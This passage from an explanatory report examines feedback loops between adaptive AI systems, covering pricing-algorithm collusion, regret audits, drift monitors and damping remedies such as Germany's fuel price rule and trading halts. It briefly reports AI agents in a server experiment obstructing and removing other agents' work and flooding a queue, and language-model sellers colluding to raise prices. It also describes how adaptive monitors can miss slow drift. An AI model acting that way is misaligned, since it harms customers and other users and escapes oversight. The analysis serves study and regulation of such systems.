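In the billing dispute, an insurer could improve on the comparison of hospitals suggested earlier by randomly choosing which ones to review more strictly. The reverse experiment is harder to justify because a hospital would have to vary its diagnoses for reasons unrelated to its patients.

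If the owner chooses the times of the changes at random, a demand shock will look like a response only by chance. A model update during the test is a bigger problem, because the result then mixes two different gains. A change in the customers causes the same problem if it alters how strongly the counterpart responds. The test can also miss a slow loop unless the owner keeps each change in place long enough for the counterpart to retrain.

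Bichler and colleagues list perturbation analysis, which covers tests of this kind, among the methods that future research on language-model sellers will need. No one seems to have published an estimate of the loop gain between two deployed AI systems.

### Exploitability and regret audits

Exploitability measures how far the parties are from a Nash equilibrium. It is the sum of how much more each party could earn by changing only its own strategy. When both lamp shops charge $16, each could earn an extra $200 a day by charging $15, so exploitability is $400. When both charge $12, neither can gain, so exploitability is zero.

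Bichler and colleagues calculated this measure for their 28 pairings of standard learning programs. It exceeded 5% of a monopolist's profit in only three pairings. The highest value was 217, for two UCB programs that stayed near the maximum price in a market where a monopolist would earn 260.

This calculation requires both sellers' costs and a model of how customers would respond to other prices, which researchers have in a simulation but regulators usually lack. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that needs only one seller's records and a plausible range for its costs. It estimates calibrated regret, the most that the seller could have gained on average by consistently replacing each price it charged with another:

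R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [u(σ(p)) − u(p)]

Here p is the price in a given round, u is the profit in that round, and T is the number of rounds. The rule σ specifies the replacements, such as "charge $15 whenever you charged $16". The rival's prices stay as they were, so the calculation ignores any retaliation. Two lamp shops that keep their prices at $16 because they fear a price war would therefore each have a regret of $200 a day.

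Allowing a different replacement for each price lets the audit detect regret that a test with a single replacement price would miss. In one example, a seller charges 0.30 to customers it knows will not pay much and matches its rival's high price of 0.66 for everyone else. No single price would earn the seller more, so the weaker test would find no regret. But the seller would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and the audit detects this.

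The seller must record the probability with which its program chose each price, the price it posted and the resulting sales. The auditor uses these records to estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices, giving more weight to prices the program rarely chose. If the seller posts a price 5% of the time and sells 40 units each time, each of those rounds counts as 40 / 0.05 = 800 units and every other round counts as zero, so the average across all rounds is 40.

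This works only if the seller tries every price often enough. With k prices up to a maximum of P, each posted with probability at least q, the margin of error after T rounds is at most

kP (1/q + 1) √(2 ln(2k² / α) / T)

where 1 − α is the level of confidence. The lamp shops' regret of $200 a day is $2 for each of their 100 potential customers. With seven prices from $10 to $16 and 95% confidence, reaching a margin of $1 per customer takes about 1.9 billion rounds if the shop posts each price 1% of the time. At 10% it takes 23 million rounds, or 44 years of repricing every minute, and the shop would have to choose at least 70% of its prices at random. The formula covers the worst case, so less data may often be enough, but it promises little to a shop that changes its prices once a day.

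In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) no longer require sellers to try every price. For untested prices, their audit assumes the sales figures that would make the seller's regret highest while remaining consistent with the records. They also show that a seller can pass by acting as if its costs were higher than they are. If a lamp cost $14 instead of $10, a shop that shared the market at $16 would earn $100 a day, and undercutting to $15 would also earn $100, so its regret would be zero. An auditor that accepts any cost up to $14 would therefore pass the two colluding shops, so the audit still depends on outside evidence of the seller's costs.

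The audit can also fail an honest seller. A seller's program needs time to find good prices again after a demand shock, a model update or a change in customers, and the auditor may count the program's mistakes during that time as regret. The method assumes a constant cost, so a seller whose costs rose halfway through may look as if it had priced badly. A seller that experiments too little fails the original audit even if it has not colluded.

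A pass does not rule out an arms race, since learners with little regret can still cycle.

### Monitoring in 2025 and 2026

The Blue Cross comparison of diagnoses with treatments seems to be the only published case from 2025 or 2026 of anyone using these tests to monitor deployed AI systems that adapt to one another. Recent work on monitoring is mostly about detecting when agents depart from their usual behaviour.

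*Agent Drift* (2026) proposes a stability index for groups of agents that work together, based partly on how often they agree and how often people have to step in. It calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when the index falls below 0.75 in three consecutive windows. In a simulation, the monitor in *Recursive Governance* (2026) flagged all seven agents whose behaviour the researchers had altered and none of the other ten. But the alterations were large, and the agents did not respond to one another, so the simulation did not test whether the monitor could detect co-adaptation.

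Both methods look for departures from normal behavior, but normal is hard to define when agents change each other. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) argues that agents naturally drift as they interact, which makes fixed baselines useless, and proposes monitoring that adapts to this drift. But an adaptive baseline can hide a slow arms race. If exaggeration grows by 1% a week and the monitor compares each week with the average of the previous four, the difference is always about 2.5%. An alarm set at 5% would never sound, even though exaggeration would be 68% higher after a year. Adding a fixed baseline would show the total change, though not what caused it.

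*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that when each agent reports to its own monitoring system, each one can look normal even when their combined behaviour reveals a problem. Companies with opposed interests have little reason to share their monitoring data. For pricing agents, Bichler and colleagues suggest that sellers record each agent's model version, instructions, memory, inputs and recommended prices, along with any human overrides. They also argue that regulators and platforms need the full sequence of transaction prices, because the same average price can come from a stable high price, a price cycle, or one seller steadily undercutting another.

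## How the drift could be damped

An owner who finds a harmful loop can slow the system's responses or tie them to something outside the loop. Slowing helps with only some loops. Suppose a loop has a gain of −1.2, so each round reverses a change and enlarges it by a fifth. If each update goes only halfway from the old value to the new one, a change of 10 becomes the average of 10 and −12, which is −1. The factor per round is now −0.1, and the swings soon die out.

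The booksellers' gain of 1.268 becomes 1.134 under the same rule. Their prices would double every five and a half rounds instead of every three, but they would still run away. In general, if each update goes a share s of the way, a gain of g becomes

1 − s + s × g

When g is above 1, this value stays above 1 no matter how small s is. Slowing adaptation therefore stops swings caused by overshooting, but only delays runaway drift.

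An outside anchor can stop both. If a share w of each new price comes from the anchor and the rest from the old rule, the gain falls from g to (1 − w) × g. The booksellers' loop, with a gain of 1.268, settles if w is more than 1 − 1/1.268, or about 21%. Either seller could have made this change alone.

| Original gain | Each update goes halfway | 25% of each update comes from an anchor |
|---|---|---|
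| −1.2 | −0.1, settles quickly | −0.9, settles slowly |
| 0.5 | 0.75, settles more slowly than before | 0.375, settles faster than before |
| 1.268 | 1.134, runs away more slowly | 0.951, settles slowly |

A loop that settles may still settle at a bad price. If bordeebook had used the cheapest used copy, at $35.54, as an anchor with a weight of 25%, its price would have settled near $180. With a weight of 50%, it would have settled at about $49.

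### Systems that update at different speeds

GAN engineers have tried training one network more slowly than the other. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer, Unterthiner and colleagues (2017) gave the generator and the discriminator separate learning rates and proved that training then converges under certain assumptions. The faster network almost finishes responding to each change in the slower one before the slower one changes again, so the slower network adapts to an opponent that has nearly settled.

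Using unequal speeds to damp the drift assumes, among other things, that the faster network would settle if the slower one stood still. In the Dirac-GAN without a gradient penalty, the discriminator would not settle, because its slope keeps growing as long as the generator is wrong. With step sizes of 0.01 for the generator and 0.1 for the discriminator, the pair still spirals outward, at about a tenth of the speed it had when both used 0.1. Adding a gradient penalty lets the discriminator settle, and unequal speeds can then damp the drift.

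Competing companies each choose how fast their own system adapts, whereas a single engineer can set the speeds of both networks in a GAN. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* examined the prices of allergy drugs at five large online retailers. Two could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily and two changed them weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more than the fastest. In a model fitted to these data, average prices were 5% higher and profits 10% higher than if all five retailers set their prices simultaneously.

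A retailer that slowed its own pricing tool could therefore raise prices for everyone. In the model, it would also earn less than an otherwise identical but faster rival. Competitors would not choose equal speeds on their own, since each gains by being either faster or slower than its rivals. The data show one-sided adaptation, in which fast retailers react to slow ones, but it is an assumption of the model that slow retailers anticipate those reactions.

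A ban on collusion would not prevent such price increases. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that pricing algorithms can harm consumers in this way without collusion.

### Germany's limit on fuel price increases

A government can slow every competitor at once. Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they can cut them at any time. Before that, prices changed up to 22 times a day on average, according to the German government's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*. The government introduced the rule to help drivers after the war in Iran drove up fuel prices, not to control pricing software. But the rule comes close to a national test of damping, because the earlier study of German stations found that many probably use such software.

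Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, compared about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change. Price cycles fell from seven or eight a day to one, but the average petrol margin over wholesale prices rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre. A second evaluation, *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy*, estimates that the rule raised petrol prices by nearly 5 cents.

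Neither evaluation found a clear effect on diesel. But diesel margins were so unstable in the weeks around the change that Jung and colleagues cannot rule out an increase as large as the one for petrol. Their study period also includes Easter and a fuel crisis, and they have no comparison group because the rule applied to every station from the same day. They call their results preliminary.

The rule made price movements less frequent but not smaller. The German cartel office's quarterly report, *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026), describes markedly fewer fluctuations. But according to Newswav's *Germany sees record swings in fuel prices under new rules*, the motoring club ADAC found record differences between the day's highest and lowest prices, averaging 14.6 cents a litre for E10 petrol and 18.4 cents for diesel. Drivers can now predict that fuel will be cheapest in the late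 morning, but those who have to refuel after noon pay more.

A limit on price increases gives a station a reason to start high. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (Denter, 2026) models a single station that sets a price at noon and can only lower it later in the day. Suppose its best margin is 10 cents when demand is low and 20 cents when demand is high, and that later demand is equally likely to be either. If demand is low at noon, a station without the rule takes a margin of 10 cents, then either 10 or 20, for an average of 12.5. Under the rule, it starts at 13.3 cents in case demand rises, then stays there if it does or drops to 10 if it doesn't, which also averages 12.5.

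In this model, the rule raises the average price only if demand varies so much that the station prefers to start at its high-demand price and sell nothing until demand rises. German stations kept selling petrol after noon, so the model is at best a partial explanation. Denter leaves out competition, and expects a stronger incentive to start high when the day has more than two periods.

Easier coordination could also explain the increase. Denter cites evidence from Italy that rare, large price changes can help petrol companies coordinate. In the earlier lamp shop example, the shop that restores the high price loses sales until its rival follows. Letting every station raise its price at the same fixed hour could remove much of that risk, though neither evaluation tested this.

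Austria introduced a similar rule in 2011, and studies disagree about its effect. According to Denter's review, Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert (2021), in *Price Effects of the Austrian Fuel Price Fixing Act*, found that it lowered prices, especially for petrol, while a laboratory experiment by Haucap and Müller found that such a rule tends to raise them. Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025), in *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets*, conclude that petrol prices fell at first but that later transparency measures reversed the effect. Unlike Germany, which publishes the prices of all stations, Austria also published only those of the cheaper half, which gave stations a reason to compete for a place on the list.

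Compliance was a problem too. Newswav's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* reports an analysis that found price increases outside the permitted time. An association of independent stations said the breaches resulted from a badly designed law and were not deliberate.

The government's first review found that prices were steadier but probably no lower, according to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*. By September the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, wanted to abolish the rule (RTL's *Spritpreise*, 2026). In December the parliament's news service reported that most participants in a meeting at the economy ministry also wanted it abolished (*Forderungen nach Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen*, 2026).

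All the competing stations in each area had to adapt to the rule. The evaluations do not show which of them used learning software, or how their programs responded to one another afterwards.

### Trading halts

A halt stops a loop completely for a short time. During the crash of 6 May 2010, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main stock-index futures contract for five seconds. Prices stopped falling and soon began to recover. US regulators then introduced pauses for individual stocks, which they later combined with moving price bands. If a stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. The exchanges also normally halt the whole market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day.

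That market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020. A year later, a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, although nobody can know how those days would have gone without them.

China had a worse experience in January 2016 with a new rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reached the second limit within minutes of reopening, and regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. Traders who expect a halt may sell while they still can, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a theoretical model that halts can increase both volatility and the chance of reaching the limit.

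AI agents could produce a magnet effect too if they learned where the limit was. For example, a seller's agent that expected a marketplace to freeze prices after a 20% rise might hurry to raise its own price before the freeze.

A halt also needs something to change while it lasts, such as new buyers arriving in a stock market. The booksellers' programs would have resumed with the same rules and the same gain. Even so, a pause whenever a price doubled would have stopped them after three rounds instead of six weeks and given a person the chance to check the prices. On Anthropic's server, pausing the agents would not have been enough, because the programs they had left running would have kept obstructing rivals.

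### Limits, anchors and penalties

A ceiling stops a runaway at a known point but does not lower the gain below it. In the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, a language model and a naive pricing program pushed each other's prices up until both charged the highest price customers would pay. A lower legal ceiling would have ended the climb sooner, probably at the ceiling itself. A floor can stop a price war, but at the customers' expense. If the lamp shops could not charge less than $14, each would earn at least $200 a day when they shared the market, compared with at most $100 at the competitive prices.

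Tying prices to costs acts directly on the loop, but an outsider has to know the costs. Germany's 2026 fuel laws try to solve this problem for wholesale fuel. According to PYMNTS, a new provision prohibits prices that "unreasonably" exceed costs. Steptoe's *Fuel Prices and Competition Law* explains that the cartel office can begin with a conspicuous gap between price and cost, and the company must then prove its costs. This rule helps with a weakness of regret audits, which is that a seller can pass one by acting as if its costs were higher. But it gives companies a reason to exaggerate their costs to the regulator.

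A penalty can lower the gain if it grows with the behaviour it is meant to restrain. Garra tested three remedies on language-model sellers that could adapt to each other in context. One remedy, a warning in the prompt, reduced prices but left some of them above the competitive level. Another, deducting the damages a seller could expect to pay for overcharging, brought prices close to that level. The deduction follows a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine does not affect the price a cartel eventually charges, but damages that rise with the overcharge lower it.

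The most effective remedy was a third seller that set prices at random. It pushed the other sellers' prices below the equilibrium calculated for a market with such an entrant, perhaps partly because a random seller cannot learn to follow a high price. A different type of algorithm similarly weakened coordination in some of the mixed markets described earlier. A real company would have little reason to set prices at random, so a platform or regulator might have to pay for one that does.

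Tying claims to facts can speed up the drift if exaggeration still carries no penalty. In the earlier example, the seller always exaggerated by 5 points more than the buyer's last discount. Suppose the buyer now tests each item and gives the test result a weight of 20% and the discounted claim 80%. To make the buyer overrate an item by 5 points as before, the seller must exceed the discount by 5 / 0.8 = 6.25 points, so its claims rise faster. The gain is still 1, but a refund or warranty that makes the seller pay for the gap between claim and truth would lower it. So would payment rules that link a hospital's price to the treatment a patient needed, if the insurer could verify that need.

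### Identities, common rules and human decisions

Some conflicts need a different arrangement between the systems as well as weaker responses. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) classify such arrangements by who governs the agents. One organization may control all of them, or several may agree on rules for a shared environment, such as a marketplace. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure without a central authority. With each successive arrangement, an individual owner can apply fewer of the controls alone.

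One organization controlled all the agents in Anthropic's server experiment, so it could have required every change to be labeled with the agent that made it and the user who requested it. The agents would still have had conflicting instructions, but they would have had less reason to mistake another agent's work for sabotage. The organization could also have required agents to ask a human before removing each other's work.

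Human decisions are slow, however. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can be overloaded faster than people can intervene. A reviewer who needs two minutes per case can handle 240 in an eight-hour day, while agents in one of Anthropic's queue tests made 2.4 million requests in a single run. Referral to a human suits conflicts that are rare and could have serious consequences, such as the deletion of another team's work.

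The queue problem needs a common protocol instead. If the system had offered each agent a slot in turn, they would have gained nothing by sending extra requests. But this works only if the system can identify the agents. Otherwise, one owner could register ten agents and get ten turns, just as the dishonest operator in the used-car simulation escaped its bad reputation by creating new sellers. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the infrastructure still missing.

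Rules also need enforcement. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues had pairs of language models run competing firms that chose how much of several products to make. The firms could collude by dividing the products between them. Some pairs had no additional rules, some had a ban on collusion in their prompts, and others had a public set of rules and penalties. For the last group, a separate program checked the market results for signs of collusion and applied only the penalties listed in advance, without directly changing the firms' decisions.

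Severe collusion occurred in 45 of 90 runs (50%) without additional rules and in 5 of 90 (5.6%) with enforced rules. The written ban alone brought no reliable improvement. Both firms could respond to each other and to the penalties, so the result is evidence about two-sided adaptation, but only in a simulation where the enforcer could see the whole market. A real regulator would have to collect that information from companies with reasons to withhold it.

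### Who could act, and at what cost

Owners can apply some of these remedies to their own systems, while others require control over both sides.

| Remedy | Who could apply it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller or less frequent updates | An owner, for its own system | A faster rival gains, and a runaway only slows down |
| A common limit on changes | A platform or the state | Sellers start high or find it easier to coordinate |
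| Halts | An owner, a platform or the state | A rush to act before the halt |
| An outside anchor | An owner that knows the true figure, or a platform or regulator that can verify it | The anchor is wrong, or a party manipulates it |
| Penalties that grow with the overcharge or exaggeration | A platform or the state | Honest parties pay when the estimate of the truth is wrong |
| Agent identities and common protocols | Whoever runs the shared environment | No one has authority over agents outside it |
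| Referral to a human | An owner or a platform | Too many cases for people to decide |

An owner that tries to damp the drift alone may lose to one that does not try. On Anthropic's server, an agent that stopped fighting could let the most persistent agent finish its migration. A hospital that stopped searching for extra diagnoses would earn less while its competitors continued. Training a program against old opponents can also leave it weaker against its current opponent.

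Joint restraint would avoid this problem, but competitors cannot always arrange it themselves. If rival shops agreed to change their prices only once a day, a competition authority might see the agreement as a way to keep prices high. A platform could impose the same limit on all its sellers, though its interests may differ from those of customers, particularly if it earns a percentage of each sale. The state can protect customers as well as sellers, but the German fuel rule shows that a public rule can also raise margins.

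Successful damping may preserve an outcome that ought to change. In an example from *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, each of two firms sets its price at 1 plus a third of its rival's price. The loop gain is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, so a disturbance almost disappears within two rounds. The price settles at 1.5, which is what a cartel of the two firms would charge, and neither firm can earn more by changing its rule. An engineer who checked only for instability would miss this problem.
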